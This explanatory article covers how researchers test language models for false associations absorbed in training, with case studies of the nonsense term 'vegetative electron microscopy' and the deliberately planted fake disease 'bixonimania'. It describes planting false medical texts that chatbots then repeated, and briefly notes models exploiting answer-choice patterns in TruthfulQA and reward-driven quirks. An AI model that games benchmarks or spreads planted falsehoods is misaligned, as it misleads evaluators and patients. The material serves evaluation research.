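# Testing language models for wrong associations learned in training

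## How a language model learns a wrong association, and what a test for one looks like

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. A chatbot is a language model with extra training that makes it answer questions. What a model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. The weights can also store mistakes, such as a false claim that appeared on many web pages or a link between two things that merely happened to appear together. Developers and outside researchers look for these mistakes by testing the finished model, because the training text is too large for anyone to read through and nobody can look up a fact in the weights as they would in an encyclopedia.

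A learned association is a link that training creates in a model between two things, so that one makes the other more likely in the model's output. Most learned associations make the model useful. For example, "capital" and "France" make "Paris" likely. A spurious association is a learned association that reflects a coincidence or surface pattern in the training text and does not hold in general. An absorbed error is a false claim that a model reproduces because training stored it in the weights.

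### Next-word training

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous collection of documents.

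Many tests use those probabilities directly, as logarithms. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a more likely token. A log probability of 0 means certainty, -0.4 corresponds to 67%, and -1.2 to 30%. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so the answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

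Finetuning follows pretraining and trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Researchers studying how models learn falsehoods often finetune a model on one. Most chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the high-scoring ones.

The next-token objective does not measure whether text is true. It weights a sentence from a hoax the same as one from a textbook, and a model lowers its error by predicting either.

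### Three routes to a wrong association

The simplest way for a language model to learn a wrong association is from false text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "garbage in, garbage out". Large training collections contain many factual errors, and models may replicate them after pretraining. Later training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

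A model can also learn a wrong association from true text, if the text contains a coincidental pattern. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and its 800-gigabyte training text. They counted how often pairs of names appeared in the same document. GPT-J named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, which appears in 5,167 documents with Google and 1,744 with Nokia. It also named France instead of Belgium as the country where the film *La Promesse* was made. The film appears in 3,420 documents with France and 87 with Belgium. Names can appear together this often even if every sentence in the documents is true.

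Training builds such a habit because guessing by co-occurrence is often right, which lowers the training error a good deal. Kang and Choi also ranked candidate answers by co-occurrence alone, without a language model. When they limited the candidates to answers of the right type, this ranking recovered about 60% of the facts in their test, as many as GPT-J did. Larger models and finetuning raised the overall accuracy, but rare pairings stayed harder than common ones, even for GPT-4. Guessing a person's birthplace from their surname is a similar shortcut.

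The last way a model can learn a wrong association is through rewards. If the scoring in reinforcement learning happens to favour an irrelevant feature, the model produces more of that feature. This is how some chat models came to mention goblins in answers about unrelated topics.

### Why training does not filter out falsehood

One might still hope that a model will learn the right answers even when its training text contains wrong ones. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the wrong answers should contradict each other, while repetition should reinforce the right one.

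*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In the other, all the wrong derivations for a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as a(b+c) = ab + c instead of ab + ac. Correct and wrong derivations were equally frequent and looked alike, so the two versions differed only in the structure of their errors.

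The score was the probability the model gave the correct derivation, divided by the total probability it gave that derivation and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. Each problem had 12 possible wrong derivations on average in the random version and one in the other. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%.

| Model size (weights) | Share of the correct answer against random errors | Share of the correct answer against one coherent false rule |
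|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million weights the random errors partly average out, and the correct answer gains nine points. Against the coherent rule it gains nothing at any size. (The readings slightly under 50% in the last column come mostly from length: the false derivations were a little shorter, and shorter strings are more probable. With lengths matched, the figures run from 46.7% to 49.3%.)

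If the false rule is coherent, the model tends to favour whichever rule appears more often. When the false rule outnumbered the correct one by 60 to 40, the model ranked the false derivation higher in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. Krestnikov found much the same on Wikipedia paragraphs. When the false versions used one consistent substitution, with every "France" turned into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", the models did not favour the true paragraphs.

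The low figures for the smallest models do not show that these models favor wrong answers, because a model that has not learned the arithmetic scatters probability over strings that never occurred in training. On a related set of problems, even a 3.5-million-weight model that had seen no false rule gave the correct answer only 64.1%. On the main set, the correct answer gains an advantage over random errors only at 86 million weights. Krestnikov repeated the contrast on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, where the correct answer held 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against the coherent rule. Those models are still small by commercial standards, and the paper makes no claim about models in commercial use. In one unexplained exception, the correct answer was favored over a single false rule of a different construction, which made only the first multiplication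 wrong (55.6% for the correct answer at 86 million weights).

The other caution is that the measure used in most earlier work, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, can exaggerate a model's preference for correct answers. Suppose the error can take ten forms. A model that copies frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the wrong answers together are just as likely. On this measure, the 86-million-weight model ranks the correct derivation higher in 87.4% of cases, but much of that apparent preference is an artefact. The first version of the paper relied on this measure, and the revised version withdraws three of the original claims: that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the effect exists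 at every model size.

These models weakly filtered out inconsistent claims, but did not filter out claims just because they were false. If larger models behave the same way, the errors to worry about in testing are those that many documents repeat in the same form.

### Absorbed, looked up or guessed

A chatbot's false answer may come from its training or from a web page it has just retrieved, since many chatbots search the web and add what they find to the text that the model continues. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, note that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. The remedy for that kind of error is to choose better sources. An error learned in training remains when the search is switched off, so switching it off is the simplest way to tell the two apart.

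A guess is harder to distinguish from a learned wrong association. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it ignored the requested day-month order), 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The training text need not have given any of those dates as his birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about a person's birthday can't work it out from other examples. The paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The usual grading then encourages models to keep guessing, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower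 the score.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of prompts with automatic checkers, similarly sorts errors into incorrect recollection of the training data, incorrect knowledge in the training data, and fabrication. Absorbed errors belong to the second type. The types are hard to tell apart in testing because a tester usually sees only the answer.

If a model gives three different birthdays when asked the same question three times, it is probably guessing. Rephrasing the question gives another clue. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right when the question is rephrased from those that recur under every phrasing. In the first case, the right answer was evidently already in the weights. A model that learned a false claim would be expected to repeat it under every phrasing, but repetition doesn't prove that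 it learned one. GPT-J answered "Google" when asked who owned Bell Labs, and it might do so under every phrasing only because the two names appear together in its training text. To be sure, a tester has to find the false claim in the training text or put it there.

### The parts of a test

Any test for a wrong association needs a suspected association, prompts on which that association would change the output, and a control that shows the output without the association. It also needs a rule for scoring outputs and a way to decide what is true. A compact experiment in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) has all five.

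The researchers suspected that finetuning on plain statements of fact teaches a model little more than which words go together. They invented countries, cities and facts about them ("The capital city of Andoria is Copperton"), so no model could have seen them before and the researchers could decide what counted as true. They finetuned three open models on ten rewordings of each fact, then measured two ratios. The first compares the probability of the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is" with the probability of a random other city. The second compares the probability of the right city after "is" with its probability after "is not".

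The first ratio was very large, with a logarithm between 13.6 and 22.1. The logarithm of the second was almost zero, at most 0.003. The models had learned to predict Copperton with near certainty, and the word "not" made almost no difference.

For the control, Zhang and colleagues finetuned the same models on text that conveyed the same facts only indirectly. Such a passage gives each of several cities a colour and then names the colour of the country's capital, so the right city appears with the country no more often than the wrong ones do. After this training, the logarithm of the second ratio rose to between 1.6 and 3.4. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 3 scored 100% on simple questions about the facts after either kind of training, so a direct probe, which tests the model on the suspect fact itself, would have shown no difference between the two. On questions that required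 joining two facts, the model scored 38.8% after training on the plain statements and 92.5% after training on the indirect text.

The "is" and "is not" prompts are a variant of paired prompts, a very common test. Usually the two prompts differ in one feature that should not affect the answer, such as a name or a turn of phrase, so a changed answer reveals a spurious association. Here the difference should have changed the answer, so an unchanged answer revealed the association.

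When researchers can train models themselves, the best comparison is with a matched control, a model trained in the same way on the same amount of text but without the false content. Tian and Rizoiu build theirs row by row, putting the true statement wherever the other model gets the false one. Further training can damage a model's performance even when the text contains no falsehoods, and without a matched control a tester would attribute all of the damage to the false text. People who test a commercial model from outside cannot train a matched control, so they have to use similar questions that the suspected error should not affect.

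The choice of scoring rule can reverse a result. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups, which differed in ways such as whether the model sees the list of possible answers and whether scores are adjusted for answer length. The two set-ups ranked the models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of -0.6 (-1 would be a complete reversal).

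### Comparing two candidate answers

One common scoring rule in tests for planted falsehoods is easy to misread. The tester chooses a true answer and a false answer in advance, has the model compute the log probability of each as a continuation of the same prompt, and checks which is higher.

Raw totals would favour short answers, since every extra token lowers the sum. Tian and Rizoiu therefore take the average log probability per token and turn the two averages into a share:

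$$\text{share of the false answer} = \frac{e^{\bar L(\text{false})}}{e^{\bar L(\text{true})} + e^{\bar L(\text{false})}}$$

where $\bar L$ is the average log probability per token. Suppose the false answer averages -0.4 and the true one -1.2. Then $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67 and $e^{-1.2}$ about 0.30, and the false answer's share is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.30), or 0.69. Anything above one half counts as a failed probe.

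A share of 0.69 measures the model's preference for the false answer over the true one, not the chance that it will write the false answer. If the false answer is five tokens long, an average log-probability of -0.4 per token gives a total of -2.0, so the probability of the whole answer is about 14%. The share depends only on the gap between the two averages, so averages of -5.4 and -6.2 also give 0.69. With one-token answers, the model would then produce the false one about once in 220 tries, the true one about once in 490, and something else the rest of the time. Qian and colleagues note that such scores are true probabilities only when they have not been adjusted for length. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which uses the same formula on models that read images, calls the result a relative preference between two fixed candidates.

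Krestnikov's objection applies here too. When the comparison includes only one false candidate, a model can pass even if it spreads its probability over a dozen other wrong answers. The two-candidate share works best as a narrower test of whether training on a particular falsehood has moved a model towards it, compared with a matched control.

### TruthfulQA and its decline

The best-known early benchmark for errors learned from training text is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a list of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The questions test for what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, false answers that are likely because people often write them. The paper distinguishes these from failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 produced a remark about glass reflecting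 light, while the largest produced the superstition about seven years of bad luck.

The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues also tested the models on control questions that had the same syntax but didn't involve a misconception, and the larger models did better on those. So unusual phrasing alone doesn't explain why the larger models were less truthful.

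That pattern no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's makers in January 2025, reported that the most capable models tended to score highest and that the best one tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. It attributed part of the change to post-training that aims at truthfulness.

A new version of TruthfulQA replaced the old multiple-choice format because models could exploit patterns in the old answer choices. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. The new version offers one true and one false answer, but it has the same problem. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations,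 and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing a question. Most of that accuracy comes from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is natural, since the right reply to a question about a myth is often "No", but a model can still use it to score higher.

TruthfulQA is still a standard part of widely used testing software. Namjoo and colleagues have released a pruned set of 476 of its 790 two-answer questions, on which their classifier does little better than chance. Like the original, the pruned set covers only misconceptions that TruthfulQA's makers had already recognised, so testing for other falsehoods requires separate tests.

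## "Vegetative electron microscopy": testing for a nonsense term with text completions

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory method that uses a beam of electrons to make images of very small surfaces. "Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist. Biologists call a bacterial cell vegetative when it is growing rather than dormant as a spore, and the word makes no sense as a type of microscopy. Even so, in April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, and several well-known language models had learned it. The error is convenient for testing because the phrase is short, nearly always has the same form, and has no correct use outside discussions of the mistake.

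### How the phrase arose

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes two unrelated accidents. In the first, the software that digitised two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* read straight across the gap between their two columns of text. A reader who commented on the story at Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn research, quoted the lines from one of the papers, from 1959. The left column has "the vegetative cell wall" and the right column has "by means of electron microscopy".

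The second accident was a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used "vegetative electron microscopy" in English captions and abstracts, apparently because of this similarity.

Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, suggested that an AI model picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and that the later papers copied machine-written text. This can't explain the 2017 paper, which appeared before any of the models that later produced the phrase. Commenters on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Hat, noticed that many of the papers print "SEM" next to the phrase, and an author who writes SEM means scanning. Mistranslation probably explains at least the early papers. The papers therefore don't show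 that any language model learned the phrase, and finding out requires testing the models.

### Completing the old papers

Instead of asking the models questions, Snoswell and colleagues gave each one a snippet of the original papers and checked whether it continued with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the snippets came from the two 1950s papers.

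Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 (2020) produced it consistently. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase (they presumably differed in details such as spacing or the words that followed), and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (both 2024) still had the error.

A ratio of 2.2 shows a clear but not overwhelming preference. Like the two-candidate share, it doesn't measure how likely the model is to write the phrase. The article, written for general readers, gives no such figures for the other models and doesn't report how many snippets the researchers tried.

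### Dating the error by comparing models

If GPT-3 produces the phrase and GPT-2 does not, the source is probably text that OpenAI added to the training data after GPT-2. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3's training text was much larger and came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the phrase most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl. Many other companies train on the same archive, which could explain why Claude 3.5 also had the error.

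This inference depends on knowing what each model was trained on. Freethink notes that the team could name Common Crawl only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 mentions it. Developers have since become more secretive about their training data, so the same comparison between two recent commercial models might show when the term entered the data but not which dataset it came from.

Even for GPT-3, the evidence is not conclusive. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, and larger models reproduce more of the rare strings in their training text. GPT-2's training text might therefore have contained the phrase without the model memorizing it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes on the same text, so testing the small versions would help to separate the effect of size from that of the text. Besides Common Crawl, OpenAI also added two collections of books to GPT-3's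 training text, which it has never described in detail. BERT is a weak comparison because it fills in blanks in a sentence and does not normally continue a text.

The comparison also doesn't identify which page the phrase came from. Common Crawl could have contained the bad scans, the Iranian papers or both. The snippets suggest the scans, because a model trained on the phrase only in modern papers would be less likely to produce it in the middle of a 1950s text on bacteria.

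### Whether the model would call it a real method

A completion shows that a phrase is likely in a certain context, not that the model would assert that the method exists. Most English speakers can complete "the moon is made of green" without believing that the moon is made of cheese. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the models predicted their invented capitals even after "is not".

Snippets from the original papers add a further problem. A model may have memorised the scanned page and be reciting it, in which case the phrase might never appear in an answer about anything else. Some other prompts would help to tell these possibilities apart:

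| Prompt | Comparison | What the phrase's appearance or acceptance would show |
|---|---|---|
| A new sentence, such as "We examined the surface of the fibres by" | The probabilities of "scanning", "transmission" and an absurd word such as "dormant" at the same point | The model uses the phrase outside the passage where it learned it |
| "Is vegetative electron microscopy an established method?" | The same question about a real method and about a newly invented one | The model asserts that the method exists |
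| "Explain how vegetative electron microscopy works." | The same request for a newly invented method | The model accepts the method when the prompt presupposes it |
| A paragraph containing the phrase, with a request to correct any errors | The same paragraph with "scanning" | The model would leave the error in place when editing a paper |

The comparison with a newly invented method matters most, because a model may accept any technical-sounding term. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time. If GPT-4o had explained how vegetative electron microscopy works, the explanation might have had nothing to do with its training text.

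*PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer questions about non-existent terms. It builds the terms from words or word fragments of real concepts, so that they sound plausible, and removes any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. That filter would remove "vegetative electron microscopy", which is on the web, but a tester could ask a model the same questions about this phrase and about a few dozen invented methods. If the model accepted them all equally often, that would reflect a general tendency to accept made-up terms. If it accepted "vegetative electron microscopy" noticeably more often, it would probably have learned the phrase in training.

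### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the phrase on 2026 models. A 2026 article in Inc. Russia, a business magazine, still names only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The nearest substitute is BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a site that compares language models, describes results for more than 80 models from 16 providers. Three language models grade each answer on whether it challenges the false premise. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other provider's, and The Stack reports that the first Claude models to break the habit of accepting false premises scored above 70%. Arena attributes the difference to training choices, since neither model size nor extra reasoning seems to produce the skill by itself.

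These results make it likely that some recent models would object to a direct question about vegetative electron microscopy. But they are weak evidence about whether the same models would still complete a snippet with the term, because BullshitBench tests whether a model notices nonsense that a user presents, while the snippets test whether it produces nonsense on its own.

A repeat of the original test would also be harder to interpret now. News sites and blogs have discussed the phrase at length since February 2025, and newer models were probably trained on some of those discussions. Such a model may be more likely than GPT-3 to complete a snippet with the phrase, but also better at explaining that the phrase is a mistake. The test would measure only the completions, so it could make the newer model look worse.

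### Searching the training text

When the training text is public, a tester can search it directly instead of inferring the source from the dates of models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes all of OLMo's training text, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

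Reading through that much text for every query would take far too long, so the tool uses an index built in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so a phrase can be found like a word in a dictionary. For each position in the model's answer, the tool looks up the longest stretch starting there that also occurs word for word in the training text. It discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one.

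Most of these matches are uninteresting runs of common words. To remove them, the tool multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the researchers' trial, it keeps 23 matches. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. The search takes about four and a half seconds.

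If an OLMo model wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", a tester could open the matching documents and see whether they were 1950s scans, Iranian papers or articles about the error. For most web documents, the tool also gives the original web address. These matches are much better evidence than a comparison of release dates, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The model might have learned the phrase from one of the documents, from all of them together or from a slightly different wording elsewhere. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train a matched model without those documents.

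Exact matching also misses variants. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on stretches of 7 tokens. Beyond 15 tokens it did much worse, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. A three-word phrase is short enough to avoid most of this problem, but a bad scan may break it up. Snoswell and colleagues give the merged text in the old papers as "vegetative electron micro...", which suggests that the last word is split at the end of a line. A search for the full phrase could then miss the page that introduced it.

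None of this works for GPT-4o or Claude, because their developers do not release the training text. Common Crawl is public, but at millions of gigabytes it is too large for most researchers outside big companies to search. Finding the phrase there would not show that a particular model was trained on it, since developers filter the archive before training and rarely publish what they keep. Snoswell and colleagues add that copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct training datasets.

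### Noticing the phrase, and filtering it out

The models were tested for this phrase only because someone had noticed it. In November 2022 a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, flagged it in a comment on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published papers. Magazinov then searched for it on Google Scholar and found more papers, as well as the 1959 article. Readers who compared the two words came up with the explanation from Farsi.

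Expertise was not enough to catch the error; someone also had to stop and check the phrase. Reviewers and editors with relevant training had approved papers containing it at several journals. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about one of these papers, the publisher replied that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The material was cellulose made by bacteria. A commenter on Language Hat found that the sentence summarised an earlier study, which had used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier later issued a correction.

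The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool that checks 130 million articles every week, now flags articles that contain the phrase. Because it searches for known phrases, it would not have found this one before the chemist did. The completion test has the same limit, because a tester has to know which snippets to use and which continuation to look for.

A developer could apply a similar keyword filter to the next model's training text. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove legitimate uses of the phrase, including their own article. The model would then be trained without the texts that explain why the phrase is nonsense.

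## Bixonimania: telling what a model has absorbed from what it has looked up

Unlike "vegetative electron microscopy", which got into language models by accident, bixonimania was planted on purpose. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented this eye condition, put texts about it on the web and asked chatbots about it. Several soon described it as real. The dates suggest that at least some of the chatbots had found the condition by searching the web, though Osmanovic Thunström presents the case mainly as a lesson about training data.

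### The planted texts

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she expected the text to get there through Common Crawl, the archive that probably also supplied "vegetative electron microscopy". On 15 March 2024 the team put blog posts about bixonimania on Medium, where anyone can publish. Two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) followed on 26 April and 6 May. The condition supposedly came from blue light, such as light from screens, and turned the eyelids pink.

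Anyone who read the preprints through would have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reports that a program detected the condition with 92% accuracy, but also states that "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Other signs take some knowledge to spot. Both preprints put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The trial also includes people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

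The abstracts contain hardly any of these warnings. The first preprint's abstract states that bixonimania affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people and doesn't mention that the condition is fictional. A search tool that passes only the abstract to a model would leave out the plainest warnings.

Before releasing the texts, the team talked to physicians, patients and others about how to avoid doing harm, but some risk remained. The first preprint claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after two weeks with blue-light glasses, so someone with a real infection might have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor.

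### What the dates show

On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats both answers from a news feature in *Nature*.

Neither Copilot nor Gemini can have taken this from the preprints. The preprint server received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* on 15 April, two days after they answered, and put it online on 26 April. Their answers therefore don't show that they overlooked the reference to Starfleet Academy.

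Training is a very unlikely source too. The blog posts were 29 days old. For a model to absorb a claim from them, its developers would have had to collect the text, train on it, and then finetune, test and release the model in that time, which normally takes months. The evidence for Copilot is more direct. According to an undated review on BusinessGhana, Copilot then ran on two OpenAI models: GPT-4, with training text up to September 2021, and GPT-4 Turbo, with text up to April 2023. Copilot could also search the web, as SmartPlanet's *ChatGPT vs. Microsoft Copilot vs. Gemini* notes.

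The remaining explanations are search and improvisation from the question. Copilot's sentence could have been improvised, since a model can call a disease intriguing and rare without any information about it. Gemini's is harder to explain that way because it links bixonimania to blue light. Smithsonian reports that some questions named bixonimania, while others asked about eyelid discolouration from blue light. Unless Gemini's question mentioned both the name and blue light, Gemini would have had to look up the missing one.

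The clearest case of a model looking something up is Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Heilig, in *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, dates its answer about the prevalence of bixonimania to 27 April 2024, and La Nación (2026) gives the figure as one in 90,000. The preprint posted the day before contains the same figure. The figure is arbitrary, so Perplexity is most unlikely to have guessed it, and no company trains and releases a model in a day. The figure may have come instead from the blog posts, one of which had a title about how many people have bixonimania, but that would still leave only six weeks to train and release a model.

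ChatGPT also gave users answers about whether their symptoms might be bixonimania, but it is harder to tell whether those answers came from training or a search. According to SmartPlanet, the free version had no information later than early 2022, so it could not have learned about the condition in training. Paying users had a version that could search. But if a user gave both the condition's name and a description, ChatGPT could have connected them without any other information about it.

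Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the blog posts, and that the lack of any filter surprised her. The speed is evidence that the chatbots were searching the web. If they were, their April 2024 answers don't show whether developers filter false medical claims out of training text, because the posts had not yet reached the filtering stage. In that case, the failure lay in which pages the search returned or in how the model used them.

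### A journal article repeats the claim

By 2026 the evidence is less clear, because the texts had been online long enough for newer models to train on them. Bixonimania had also appeared in a peer-reviewed medical journal, *Cureus*, which published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra in November 2024. The article reports on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. The journal's reviewers accepted it, although it calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles) and cites the second preprint.

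*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), states that the article contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the editorial staff no longer had confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server also withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

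Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. That is plausible, since the article contains no jokes that would reveal the condition was invented. Confirming it would have required asking the same chatbots the same questions before and after the article appeared.

The texts differ in ways that could help trace an answer to its source. The figure of one in 90,000 points to the first preprint or the blog posts. A description of bixonimania as a form of periorbital melanosis points to Banchhor and colleagues, because the preprints use the term "hyperpigmentation" and describe a pink hue. Such details can identify the document, but the model could have read it either in training or through a search.

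### Controls that would separate the explanations

The tests below would distinguish an answer that the chatbot looked up from one that its model absorbed in training or improvised. The table lists the planted details that a model could not work out from the name alone, such as blue light, pink eyelids and the prevalence.

| Test | Looked up | Absorbed | Improvised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about "bixonimania" with search off | The planted details disappear | The planted details remain | The answer has details, but not the planted ones |
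| Ask the same of a model whose training text ends before 15 March 2024, with search off | No planted details | No planted details | Much the same as for a newer model |
| Describe the symptoms without the name, with search on | The name can appear | The name can appear | The name does not appear |
| Describe the symptoms without the name, with search off | The name does not appear | The name can appear | The name does not appear |
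| Repeat the first question many times | No planted details in any answer | The same planted details recur | The details change from answer to answer |

A tester can mostly rule out looked-up answers by switching search off, but can't always be sure that a chat app has really stopped searching. It is safer to call the model through the developer's programming interface without a search tool. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is safer still, because it can run on a computer with no internet connection.

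The two models in the training-date comparison should come from the same developer and be as similar as possible. The newer model's training text should end before April 2026, when *Nature* published its feature, because later text includes articles that expose the error, as happened with "vegetative electron microscopy".

Osmanovic Thunström asked questions that described only symptoms. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. Since she never typed the name, the chatbot can't have been accepting a term she supplied. But unless search is off, this test can't show whether the chatbot absorbed the term in training or looked it up. The order of the suggestions is mildly reassuring about the practical danger, because most people with pink eyelids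 would have seen the real conditions first.

Repetition matters because a chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a model names bixonimania in 5% of conversations about sore eyelids. The chance that the name appears in none of ten conversations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The tester would need about 60 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

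### The wording of the question

ChatGPT was sceptical about bixonimania on 11 March 2026 but described it as a real condition days later. One answer from each date isn't enough to show why they differed. The developer may have replaced the model in between, but the change could equally have come from random sampling, from a search that ran on one day and not the other, or from a difference in the question.

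Wording alone changed some answers. "Is bixonimania real?" is a request to check whether the condition exists, whereas the word "bixonimania" by itself reads like a request for information about a real condition. A patient is more likely to enter the second kind of prompt.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this difference under controlled conditions. The researchers turned the wrong options from 179 multiple-choice exam questions into 537 false statements, each in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They gave the statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three kinds of prompt. The first asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to it, and in the third, a professor asked for academic papers.

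Models generally objected to the false statements less often when the user wanted resources or papers than when the user asked for verification. The gap was smaller for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the responses to the information-seeking prompts contained some objection. Nearly a third of the responses to these prompts (29.4%) combined an objection with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1%. Models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

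Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the phrases that counted as objection or agreement. Its agreement with native speakers ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two native speakers ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. The model's labels are reliable enough for differences this large, but small differences between languages call for more caution.

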